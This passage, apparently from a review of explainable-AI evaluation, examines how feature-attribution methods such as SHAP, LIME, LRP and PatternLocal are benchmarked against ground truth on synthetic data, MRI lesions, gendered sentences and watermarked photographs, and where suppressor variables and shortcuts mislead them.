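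Some of the remaining 31% may correctly describe the networks. Comparing part of a photograph with its surroundings makes it easier to recognise that someone has brightened that part. The surroundings are then suppressors, which can receive a score under a model-based standard but not under the SAP. The procedure guarantees that an accurate model uses the marked region, but not that the model ignores everything else.

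Agarwal and colleagues designed synthetic data for the same purpose. By default, their generator produces 20 features and ten well-separated clusters. The features are independent within each cluster, so a model cannot use C and D in place of A and B. For each cluster, a random mask selects about a quarter of the features, and the label depends on a weighted sum of them. This mask is the cluster's ground truth. According to a theorem in the appendix, the most accurate model will rely on the features the mask selects, in the same order of importance.

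The proof assumes that a model which relies on other features could always be replaced by a more accurate one, but the gain in accuracy can be negligible. Each cluster's centre lies 6 units along one feature, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. If this feature has a weight of 0.8 and the only other feature in the mask has a weight of −0.6, the weighted sum averages 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1. If the label is positive whenever the sum is above zero, fewer than one case in a million in the cluster is negative. A model can therefore ignore the other feature and call the whole cluster positive with practically no loss of accuracy.

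The clusters create another problem because a model must identify the cluster to determine which mask applies. It does this mainly from the feature that sets the cluster apart, but the mask may mark that feature as unimportant. A method that compares the input with a distant baseline could then give the feature a high score, which would be correct for the model but wrong by the ground truth.

The theorem also covers only the most accurate model. On the synthetic data, OpenXAI's neural network reached 90.32% accuracy and its logistic regression 81.76%. The logistic regression cannot follow ten different masks, because it has one set of weights for all clusters. For logistic regression models, however, Agarwal and colleagues used the model's own coefficients as the ground truth. On a credit dataset, the gradient got perfect scores, while SHAP ordered 60% of feature pairs correctly, compared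 with 50% for random attributions. The gradient's perfect scores follow from the choice of ground truth, since the gradient of a linear model is proportional to its coefficients.

### Using models with a known computation

In 2021, Guidotti proposed testing explanations on rule-based classifiers. These classifiers are not trained, so there is no need to check what they have learned. Their rules specify which features decide each case, so the tester can read the correct explanation from them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that such classifiers suit only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME. Methods that need a network's gradients or internal activity cannot run on a list of rules.

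Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also be made to carry out a prescribed computation. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained so that their internal steps match a chosen design. Both give access to gradients, but their weights may differ from those produced by ordinary training, so an attribution method could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

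Knowing what the model computes is also not enough to determine the correct scores. In the Gaussian example, the optimal model's weights are known exactly, but the standards still differ on x2.

### Removing one part at a time

The ground truth can also come from the trained network itself. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth took this approach in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in 50 classes. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of part variants determines its class. To measure the importance of the wings, the tester generates the same image without them, with the background behind them now visible, and records how much the network's output changes. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on such images.

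In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. The importance of part j is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the network's output. If the network relies on C instead of A, then C gets the importance, so the mismatch disappears by definition. They used three types of data:

- Binary images. Black-and-white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds, in 47 classes, because three of the 50 became duplicates without colour. Removing a part sets its pixels to zero. The network is a ResNet50, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.89.
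- Time series. The distance from the bird's centre to each successive point on its outline, for up to 1,251 points. Parts are removed from the image before the outline is converted. The classifier has an F1 score of 0.63.
- Tabular data. Three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if 0.5 · sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx3/2) exceeds 0.6. "Removing" a feature here means lowering it by one step. The network has an F1 score of 0.98.

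Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low accuracy on time series does not matter, because the ground truth describes whatever the network does.

The comparison covers nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP (a version of SHAP for time series) separately. The similarity score scales the explanation and the ground truth to each sum to 1, takes the smaller of the two values at each position, and adds these up. An explanation that matches the ground truth exactly scores 1. The AUC columns give a version of the AUROC that compares important positions with randomly chosen ones.

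| Method | Images, similarity | Images, AUC | Time series, similarity | Time series, AUC | Tabular, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
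| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE (local rules) | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

No method did well on all three data types. On the images, LIME had the highest AUC and the lowest similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided each image into segments, which separated the bird from the background, but then failed to identify the right parts of the bird. The table has no baseline that ignores the network, such as the bird's silhouette, which would separate bird from background just as well. KernelSHAP's near-zero similarity on time series may have a similar practical cause, because it treated every time point as an independent feature.

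The gradient's 0.980 on tabular data is weak evidence of its quality. The ground truth is the change in output when a feature is lowered by 0.01, which is a standard way to approximate a gradient, so the ground truth and the method measure almost the same thing. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead compared the input with zero.

The two questions can have opposite answers. At the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sine curve for x1 is flat, so lowering x1 by one step barely changes the weighted sum. But setting x1 to zero removes its whole contribution, which is the largest of the three.

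| Change to each feature | x1's share | x2's share | x3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by 0.01 | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Set to 0 | 65% | 23% | 12% |

A tester who uses interventions has to decide how large to make them, and should compare only methods designed to answer the same question.

### Suppressors and interacting parts

Like a removal test, a ground truth built from interventions on single inputs gives importance to any suppressor that the model uses. In the Gaussian example, setting each sensor to zero at the input (0.5, −1) gives x2 two thirds of the importance. An explanation that satisfies the SAP by giving all the importance to x1 would therefore have a similarity of only 0.33 to this ground truth, while marginal SHAP would score a perfect 1.

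The answer changes if the tester removes the source of the disturbance instead of the sensor reading. At this input, the shared disturbance has lowered x1 by 1.012 and accounts for all of x2. Without it, the readings would be 1.512 and 0, and the output would be 0.703 · 1.512 = 1.063, the same as before. The disturbance doesn't affect the optimal model's output, although the reading of x2 affects it strongly. Simulations allow both interventions, so the tester needs to state whether "part j" refers to an input or to a component of the data-generating process.

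Removing one part at a time also misses joint effects. Suppose a network can recognise a bird's class from either its beak or its wings. Removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get an importance of zero, although removing them together would change it. If the network needs both parts, removing either one changes the prediction, so each gets the full credit.

| The network needs | Drop without beak | Drop without wings | Drop without both |
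|---|---|---|---|
| Either part | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues cite the first case as a problem for removal tests, which would score whichever feature they remove first as useless. It is also a problem for a ground truth built from single removals. If these two parts are the only ones that matter, all the true scores are zero and cannot be scaled to add up to 1, so the similarity score is undefined.

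For FunnyBirds, the tester could find all the joint effects by removing every combination of parts, because six parts allow only 64 versions of each bird. Dividing a joint effect between the beak and the wings would still require a rule, such as the Shapley value, and a benchmark that adopts this rule will favour methods that use it too. Testing every combination is impossible with 1,251 separate time points.

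### Taking the answer from the true score function

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, again uses a ground truth that does not depend on the trained network. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score function, and the scores, with a little noise, determine the label. Only five or six of the features enter these functions. In the interaction task, for example, the scores are x0·x1 + x2, x3·x4 + x5 and x0·x3 + x1·x4.

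To find a feature's true importance for one input, Katakam calculates the slope of the correct class's score and multiplies it by the feature's distance from its average. Katakam includes only inputs that the network classifies correctly, reasoning that the network may use other features when it is wrong, so the true function would no longer describe what it did.

This filter removes only the mismatches that lead to a wrong answer. The network that uses C and D is right about most inputs, so all of those inputs would stay in the test.

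The paper also introduces an attribution method, AGOP-IxG, which filters the network's gradient to keep the directions that are strong across the training data. The table shows the share of importance that each method gave to the irrelevant features, so lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.1% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
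| Sparse nonlinear | 85.1% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Interaction | 84.0% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

AGOP-IxG had the lowest share in every task, but it may not describe the networks best. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, so they must have memorised some of the noise, and may have used irrelevant features to do so. A method that gives those features importance would then be correct about the network but score worse here. AGOP-IxG filters the gradient through an average over the training data, which could hide the network's use of these features.

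Katakam attributes the networks' test errors on the two nonlinear tasks to label noise that no model could avoid. For the interaction task, however, the best possible accuracy is about 89% by an approximate calculation. Roughly a third of the network's errors on that task must therefore have other causes, so even this simple check shows that the network does not fully follow the true function.

The labels don't fully determine the ground truth. Each label depends only on which class has the highest score, so adding 10 · x0 to all three scores would leave every label unchanged but make x0 dominate the ground truth. No network could learn this change from the labels, because the data would be exactly the same.

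The other problem is that the slope rule and Shapley values treat products differently. In x0·x1 + x2, with all three features at 1 and averages of zero, the slope rule gives each feature a third of the importance. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give a quarter each to x0 and x1 and half to x2, because they divide the product between its two factors. SHAP would therefore lose points in the interaction task even if it were calculated exactly for a perfect network.

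If the true function is known, the tester can check the network more directly than by filtering for correct answers. The tester makes the same small changes to the inputs of the network and the optimal model, and compares how their outputs change. In the Gaussian example, the optimal model's log-odds change by 6.94 per unit of x1 and by −7.03 per unit of x2. If a trained network's log-odds change at similar rates across the test data, the derived scores apply to it approximately. With three classes, the comparison should use differences between class scores, which stay the same when all the scores shift together.

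## Testing on realistic images and text

Images of tetrominoes on random noise are very unlike brain scans, so a method that fails on such images might still work in a hospital. For a more realistic test, testers can insert their own signal into real scans, sentences or photographs, but they then know less about how the data were generated. Nobody can write down the noise covariance of a brain, so testers cannot derive an optimal model. The real data may also contain information about the target that the testers did not insert.

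When a tester inserts a signal into real images or text, how much the tester knows about which features are informative depends on where the labels come from. If the signal alone determines the label and the tester adds it to examples at random, the real material contains no information about the label, however complicated it is. But if the label describes the real material, as with photographs of cats and dogs, the tester knows only whether the inserted feature is informative. Haufe's group has used the first design for brain scans and text, and the second for photographs.

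### Lesions in brain scans

In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) drew artificial lesions on MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, which accompany ageing and some neurodegenerative disorders. Each slice has three to five lesions at random positions. The lesions in a slice are either all regular or all irregular, and the network has to tell which.

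The two types differ in compactness, which is

4π · area / perimeter².

This measure is 1 for a circle and smaller for any other shape. Regular lesions score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. A rectangle six times as long as it is wide, for example, scores 0.38. The distinction between regular and irregular lesions has no medical meaning, but Oliveira and colleagues chose it because a task with healthy and diseased brains would have no clear ground truth for the healthy class.

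The correct explanation consists of the lesion pixels. The simulation multiplies the lesions with the scan, so the tissue underneath still affects their brightness. The network can estimate this effect from nearby tissue, so that tissue can act as a suppressor. The ground truth may be slightly too narrow, because to recognise that a lesion is round, a network also has to detect where it ends. The pixels just outside the edge therefore help to reveal the class, but the benchmark counts importance attributed to them as an error.

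The network was VGG-16, pre-trained on a different task, as is common in medicine because labelled scans are scarce. One version was pre-trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other to predict a person's sex from 24,924 MRI slices without lesions. Oliveira and colleagues then trained both versions on the lesion task at five levels of fine-tuning, from updating only the first block of convolutional layers to updating the whole network.

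They trained 15 networks for each level, kept the most accurate ones, and scored the explanations for 2,371 test images that all the kept networks had classified correctly. The metric was precision, the fraction of the n top-ranked pixels that lie inside lesions, where n is the number of pixels the lesions cover.

Accuracy and explanation quality were strongly correlated, and both generally improved with more fine-tuning. The networks pre-trained on photographs were consistently more accurate than those pre-trained on scans, but at the two lowest levels of fine-tuning their explanations were worse for every attribution method. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, pre-training on scans led to better explanations throughout.

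Deconvolution, the DeConvNet method that Kindermans and colleagues had examined, showed the largest difference. After pre-training on photographs, its maps showed a regular grid, roughly in the shape of the brain, instead of the lesions. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that representations of everyday objects left over from pre-training interfere with methods that pass a network's activity back to the input. This is plausible, but the two kinds of pre-training also differed in task and amount of data, so the type of image may not be the only cause.

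The quality of the explanations also varied from very good to very poor between images, although the networks had classified all of these images correctly. A method's average score is therefore weak evidence that a doctor can trust the map for a particular patient.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

With text, a tester can keep the real material almost identical across classes. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books. The model has to identify which version it is given.

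In the first of two datasets, every gendered word changes, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the second, only gendered words that refer to the subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same. This is harder because the model has to work out which gendered words refer to the subject. The changed words are the ground truth. Four annotators marked them by hand after GPT-4 proved inconsistent at the task.

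Most other words appear equally often in all three classes, so they are uninformative on their own. Verbs are an exception that Wilming and colleagues seem to have overlooked. The non-binary version is "They touch the heart of their Aunt", so "touches" rules out the non-binary class. In an appendix example, "Paul loves his dog", they mark "Paul" and "his" as informative but not "loves". That would be correct with only two classes, and the example seems to date from such a version. With three classes, a method would lose points for correctly highlighting the verb.

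The main model was BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text. It represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines these embeddings in attention layers. Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT on their sentences. They also trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch. The table shows accuracy on the test sentences.

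| Model | Parts trained on the sentences | All gendered words change | Only subject words change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT | Output layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT | Output layer, new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT | Output layer, pre-trained embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT | Output layer, pre-trained embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network | Everything, from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

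They scored eight attribution methods by mass accuracy, the share of importance on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best for every BERT model. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder dataset but often exceeded it on the other. Part of this gap comes from the metric, because random scores do better when more words count as ground truth. In the sentence about the aunt, random scores would place on average 2/7 (0.29) of the importance on the ground truth if only "she" and "her" count, and 3/7 (0.43) if "aunt" also counts.

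None of the methods matched a baseline that measures the covariance between each word and the class without using the model. This baseline has an advantage here because the relationship between words and classes is mostly linear. Nearly all the methods did much better on the small network than on BERT, and multiplying the input by the gradient came close to the baseline there.

Wilming and colleagues attribute BERT's lower scores partly to gender bias from pre-training. BERT may have learned to associate "kitchen" with women and "car" with men, and may still rely on such words even though they are useless for this task. They measured what they call explanation bias by dividing each model's mass accuracy by that of BERT without further training. In the dataset where all gendered words change, training the embeddings improved explanations more than training only the output layer, although accuracy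 was almost the same. They conclude that much of the bias is in the embeddings.

The evidence for this is indirect. Mass accuracy falls by the same amount whether the misplaced importance is on "kitchen" or on a full stop, and several methods gave the full stop a score in the example sentence. A more direct test, which the dataset makes easy, would compare the scores of "kitchen" in the female and male versions of the same sentence.

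The model with trained embeddings and attention gave worse explanations than the one with trained embeddings alone, but it was trained with a learning rate 2,000 times lower, so its embeddings may have barely changed. The small network lacks pre-training and also has far fewer layers. Training a full-sized BERT from scratch on the same sentences would help separate the effects of pre-training and the number of layers, if it could learn the task from so little text.

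### Watermarks on cats and dogs

For the 2026 study *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some of them. They created three training settings:

- Confounded. The watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced. It is on half of the images in each class.
- No watermark. It is absent.

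In the balanced setting, the watermark is uninformative but could act as a suppressor. Where it covers part of an animal, the network might use the rest of the watermark to estimate and remove its effect.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks in each setting, with five random splits of the data and five starting points per split. They tested the networks on all three kinds of data. The table shows the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for telling cats from dogs.

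| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded model learned the shortcut. On confounded data, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 80, and combining it with the information in the photographs raises the model's score slightly above that of the other models. On balanced data, the AUROC falls to 79.0 because the model gives some cats with a watermark a higher "dog" score than dogs without one. Removing all watermarks lowers the AUROC less because it shifts the scores in the same direction, towards "cat", and the AUROC depends only on how the images rank.

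An attribution method that reveals what a model has learned should therefore give different results for the confounded model. To test this, the researchers explained each model's output for every test image twice, once with the watermark and once without. They then divided the average absolute importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means this area receives about 24% of the total importance.

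The next table gives this ratio for images with a watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. LRP-ε is close to the basic form of LRP, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Method | Confounded model | Balanced model | No-watermark model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
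| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness of the image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the same images without a watermark, every ratio was between about 1.0 and 1.2. So the edge filter and image brightness, which do not use the model, respond to the watermark about as strongly as the attribution methods do.

### Five hypotheses

The researchers had set out five possible explanations, each with its own prediction:

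- Informativeness. The watermark should receive clearly more importance in the confounded model than in the other two. Because it is always in the same place, its absence is also informative there, so the area should matter whether or not the watermark is present. In fact, the confounded model's ratios were only slightly above the balanced model's and below those of the no-watermark model. Without the watermark, the area was close to average.
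- Suppression. The balanced model should give the watermark more importance than the no-watermark model. The opposite happened.
- Novelty. Only the model that had never seen a watermark should highlight it. This model did have the highest ratios, but the other two also highlighted the watermark.
- Salience. Any visually prominent structure should receive importance, whatever the model has learned. The ratios should then depend mainly on whether the watermark is in the test image, which fits the results best.
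- None of these, or a mixture. The differences between the models suggest that novelty and informativeness also contribute a little.

The researchers compared the size of these effects using R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The training setting explained 8% to 31% across all three models, mostly because the no-watermark model differed from the others. When the researchers compared only the confounded and balanced models, the training setting explained at most 3%.

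The 3% understates how much the confounded and balanced models differ, because the calculation pools images with and without a watermark, and the large variation due to the watermark's presence makes any other effect look small. Among watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between the two models explains roughly 9% of the variation for Deconvolution, 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. Adding the watermark also raises the LRP-αβ ratio by about 40% more in the confounded model than in the balanced one. The attribution maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but too little to recognise it reliably from a single map.

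Another objection is that whether an importance score is correct depends on the standard used. The no-watermark model has never seen a watermark, so a data-based ground truth gives the watermark no importance. But the model's AUROC falls from 89.8 to 84.7 on confounded data, which shows that watermarks affect its output, so a high score may be correct under a model-based standard. The study's image pairs could be used to check this by comparing the model's output for each photograph with and without the watermark, and testing whether larger changes go with higher importance. If so, the maps describe the models better than the small R² suggests.

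### Brightness and colour encoding

A watermark both brightens an area and adds sharp edges. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures still showed the same things, the networks were about as accurate as before, and the edge filter returned the same result, but the watermark pixels now had low values instead of high ones.

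Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, as did LRP-αβ in at least some settings. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ therefore seem to respond more to edges, and the other three methods mainly to high pixel values.

The first result follows from the formulas for a linear model. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each pixel its weight times its value, and so does basic LRP. Inverting the colours turns a bright pixel's value of 0.9 into 0.1. The equivalent linear model has a weight of the same size and the opposite sign, so the pixel's absolute score shrinks to a ninth. The zero baseline is a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. Defenders can say that comparing an image with black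 and comparing it with white are different questions and deserve different answers, but someone who wants to know whether the network relies on a watermark would not expect the answer to depend on whether the software stores white as 1 or 0.

The study also tested a change that affects the whole image, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded model again learned the shortcut. Its AUROC was 96.8 on confounded data but 64.3 on balanced data.

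They then measured the share of importance that fell on the lightness values. For four of the five methods, this share was highest for bright images and lowest for dark ones, whichever model the method explained. This is clearly wrong by a data-based standard in the confounded setting, where only animal images are darkened, so a dark image's lightness is just as informative as a bright one's.

Deconvolution was the exception. For the confounded model, it gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images, and for the other two models it showed no noticeable difference, as it should. But it also highlighted watermarks in every setting and produced grids on the brain scans, so this success may not extend to other tasks.

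### The watermark on the horse photographs

These results bear on one of the best-known successes of attribution. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was a confounder because it was more common in one of the classes. The case became a standard example of attribution revealing shortcuts, and Haufe and colleagues cite finding such shortcuts as one of the purposes people expect attribution to serve.

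*Feature salience* questions whether the map showed that the model had learned to use the watermark, because LRP also highlights watermarks that are unrelated to the class. It does not dispute that the watermark was confounded.

A rough calculation shows that one map would be weak evidence of a shortcut in the experiment with cats and dogs. Suppose a user considers the watermark highlighted if its pixels receive at least 1.5 times the average importance. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, LRP-αβ highlights the watermark in about 95% of watermarked images for the confounded model, 71% for the balanced model and 98% for the no-watermark model. If the user at first thinks the confounded and balanced models are equally likely, seeing one map that highlights the watermark should raise their probability of a shortcut from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.71), or 57%.

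A reasonable defence of LRP is that a map only has to suggest where to look. The map did this in the horse case by drawing attention to the watermark, which the researchers then found was specific to one class. But an edge filter would also have drawn attention to the watermark, and neither would help much with a shortcut that is hard to see, such as a slight difference in colour between two cameras.

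They could also object to absolute values, which discard the sign of each score. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in the confounded model, while positive and negative scores within it might largely cancel in the balanced model. Adding up the signed scores could therefore distinguish the two models better than the published ratio does. The study also used only one type of network for each task and the software's default settings.

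More direct checks can confirm a suspected shortcut. The user can count how often the watermark occurs in each class to see whether it is informative, then erase it from some images to see whether the model's predictions depend on it. In the balanced setting, the count would show that the watermark is uninformative, even if erasing it changed the output.

The same problem could affect other apparent successes, since brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. It could also affect benchmarks such as the MRI study by Oliveira and colleagues. There, a higher signal strength makes the lesions whiter, so a method that only responds to brightness could score well without reflecting what the network has learned. *Feature salience* calls for benchmarks in which the informative features match their surroundings more closely. A tester could add brain lesions that change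 the texture of the tissue but not its average brightness, and see which methods still find them.

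## Designing attribution methods from the analysis

In the Gaussian example, most attribution methods assign importance to the suppressor x2 because the optimal model uses it to cancel noise. Once a derivation has identified the cause of such an error, a designer can look for a quantity that the cancellation doesn't affect. Haufe and his co-authors have developed a series of methods this way. Each method has to pass the test that the earlier ones failed, and should also be tested on problems its designers did not have in mind.

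### The Pattern transformation

To convert the weights of a linear model into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues measured in their brain-imaging paper how much each feature varies along with the output. This is the slope from a regression of the feature x_j on the output f:

p_j = Cov(x_j, f) / Var(f).

The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with x_j is the same weighted sum of the covariances between x_j and each feature. For all features at once, this gives

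p = Σx · w / Var(f),

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features. The division only changes the scale, so many users leave it out.

In the Gaussian example, Σx has the rows (1.8, 0.506) and (0.506, 0.5), and the weights are (0.703, −0.711). Multiplying them gives

- x1: 1.8 · 0.703 − 0.506 · 0.711 = 0.905
- x2: 0.506 · 0.703 − 0.5 · 0.711 = 0.

The formula that Wilming and colleagues derived for this example gives x1 a smaller score of 0.202, which corresponds to the covariance within each class instead of the total covariance. The suppressor, x2, scores zero with either covariance. It consists only of the shared disturbance, which the model has removed from its output, so x2 and the output do not vary together.

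The result also holds for any number of features. If the signal pattern is a, the noise covariance is Σ and the target has a variance of 1, then Σx = Σ + a·aᵀ and the optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹a. Therefore

Σx · Σ⁻¹a = a + a · (aᵀΣ⁻¹a) = (1 + aᵀΣ⁻¹a) · a.

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the transformation recovers the signal pattern up to scale. It also corrects misleading signs. When x2 carries a little signal (ε = 0.1), its weight is negative, but its Pattern score is positive and a tenth of x1's.

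### Where the transformation fails

The proof requires optimal weights. Developers often regularise a model by penalising large weights during training, which can leave part of the disturbance in the output. The table shows what happens in the Gaussian example when the model relies less on x2.

| Weight of x2 relative to x1 | Pattern score of x2 relative to x1 |
|---|---|
| −1.012 (optimal) | 0 |
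| −0.506 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.28 |

The less the model uses x2, the more importance x2 receives. The output of a model that ignores x2 still varies with the disturbance, because x1 contains the disturbance. By a model-based standard, these scores are reversed.

Replacing the model's output with the true target would give x2 a score of zero for every model, but the scores would then describe only the data. Scores calculated from the output can differ little from these. For example, the Pattern scores for unregularised linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, are exactly proportional to the differences between the class averages, which anyone could calculate without the model.

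The transformation also depends on the covariance estimate. If the tester estimates the noise correlation as 0.7 instead of 0.8, x2 gets a score of −0.044. If the tester assumes no correlation, x2 gets −0.356, which is more than a quarter the size of x1's score. Such errors can occur when the covariance comes from different recordings than those used to train the model. For a 64 × 64 image, the tester needs only the covariance of each pixel with the output, which is 4,096 numbers, rather than the full covariance matrix, which has 8.4 million distinct entries. Estimating these 4,096 numbers still takes enough data, because with 100 cases the correlation between an uninformative feature and the output can easily reach 0.2 by chance.

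Brain researchers use the transformation widely despite these limits. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a regularised model of the connections between 400 brain regions and averages the result over 40 splits of the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only absolute values, because regularisation and correlations between sources can affect the signs.

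### A pattern for every unit of a network

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model with its own pattern. For units that output zero below a threshold, they estimate the pattern from the cases in which the unit is active. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with the patterns in place of the weights to show which part of the input carries the signal. PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern entry, which divides the output among the inputs.

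Both methods pass the test with a single linear unit. For the input (0.5, −1), PatternAttribution assigns the full output of 1.063 to x1 and nothing to x2. In deep Taylor decomposition, this corresponds to (−1.012, −1), the root point that accounts for the noise covariance.

With a second layer, PatternNet and PatternAttribution can fail. Suppose two linear hidden units compute h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and the output is h1 − 2.012 · h2, which is the same function as before, x1 − 1.012 · x2. The pattern for the output unit is (1, 0), so all the importance goes to h1. But h1 varies with both sensors, and its pattern is (0.70, 0.30), so both methods give x2 30% of the total. The suppressor's score is guaranteed to be zero only at the layer where the network cancels the noise, which here is the output layer rather than the first layer.

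This may partly explain the weaknesses on nonlinear benchmarks that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* mentions, although the networks in those benchmarks also have nonlinear units.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen avoid the layers altogether. Their method, PatternLocal, needs only a linear approximation of the model near the input, called a surrogate, which LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient can supply. It works as follows:

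1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by grouping pixels into segments called superpixels.
2. Fit the surrogate around the input and record its weights.
3. Apply the surrogate to the real training data.
4. Give each training case a weight that falls with its distance from the input. A setting called the bandwidth determines how fast.
5. Regress each feature on the surrogate's output, using these case weights and a penalty λ to keep the result stable.

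The score of feature j is its weighted covariance with the surrogate's output, divided by the sum of λ and that output's weighted variance. The real data preserve the correlations between features, which LIME's own samples lack.

Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate this on an XOR problem with a suppressor. The features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d,

where s1, s2 and d are independent normal variables. The target is positive if s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best model multiplies x1 − x3 by x2 + x3, which equals s1 · s2.

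For example, let s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and d = 1. The gradient is then (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x3 receives a quarter of the importance. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives (1, 2, 0). PatternLocal thus assigns no importance to the suppressor but still assigns it to x1 and x2, although they are informative only in combination.

The paper presents the zero as valid for any local weighting that depends only on distance, but calculates it from the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when the cases are weighted. In a very small neighbourhood, the data look evenly spread in all directions, and the method returns the surrogate's weights unchanged. The next table gives the suppressor's share for the same input when d has variance 1 and the case weights follow a normal curve.

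| Standard deviation of the curve | Share of importance for x3 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

A wide neighbourhood works well here because the noise has the same covariance everywhere. If the covariance differed between regions, a wide neighbourhood would mix them, and a narrow one would contain too few cases for a good estimate.

### Results for PatternLocal

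Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four XAI-TRIS tasks, leaving out the multiplicative one, and used only classifiers with at least 90% accuracy. They report that PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods in the XOR task and in the task with moved and rotated shapes, except that the Sobel and Laplace edge filters did as well or better in the latter task when the background was correlated.

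One experiment tested why PatternLocal improves on the other methods by gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise in the XOR task while keeping the signal strength constant. The other methods got worse as the correlation increased, while PatternLocal remained stable. This is good evidence that its advantage comes from how it handles correlated noise.

The results on brain scans are less favourable. Gjølbye and colleagues used 7,500 slices with artificial lesions, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and grouped the pixels into superpixels for PatternLocal and LIME. They evaluated each importance map as a whole, then only the parts with a score above 0.9 out of 1. The table converts their results to the metrics used earlier, so higher is better.

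| Method | Earth mover's score, all | Mass accuracy, all | Earth mover's score, above 0.9 | Mass accuracy, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.834 | 0.03 | 0.898 | 0.17 |
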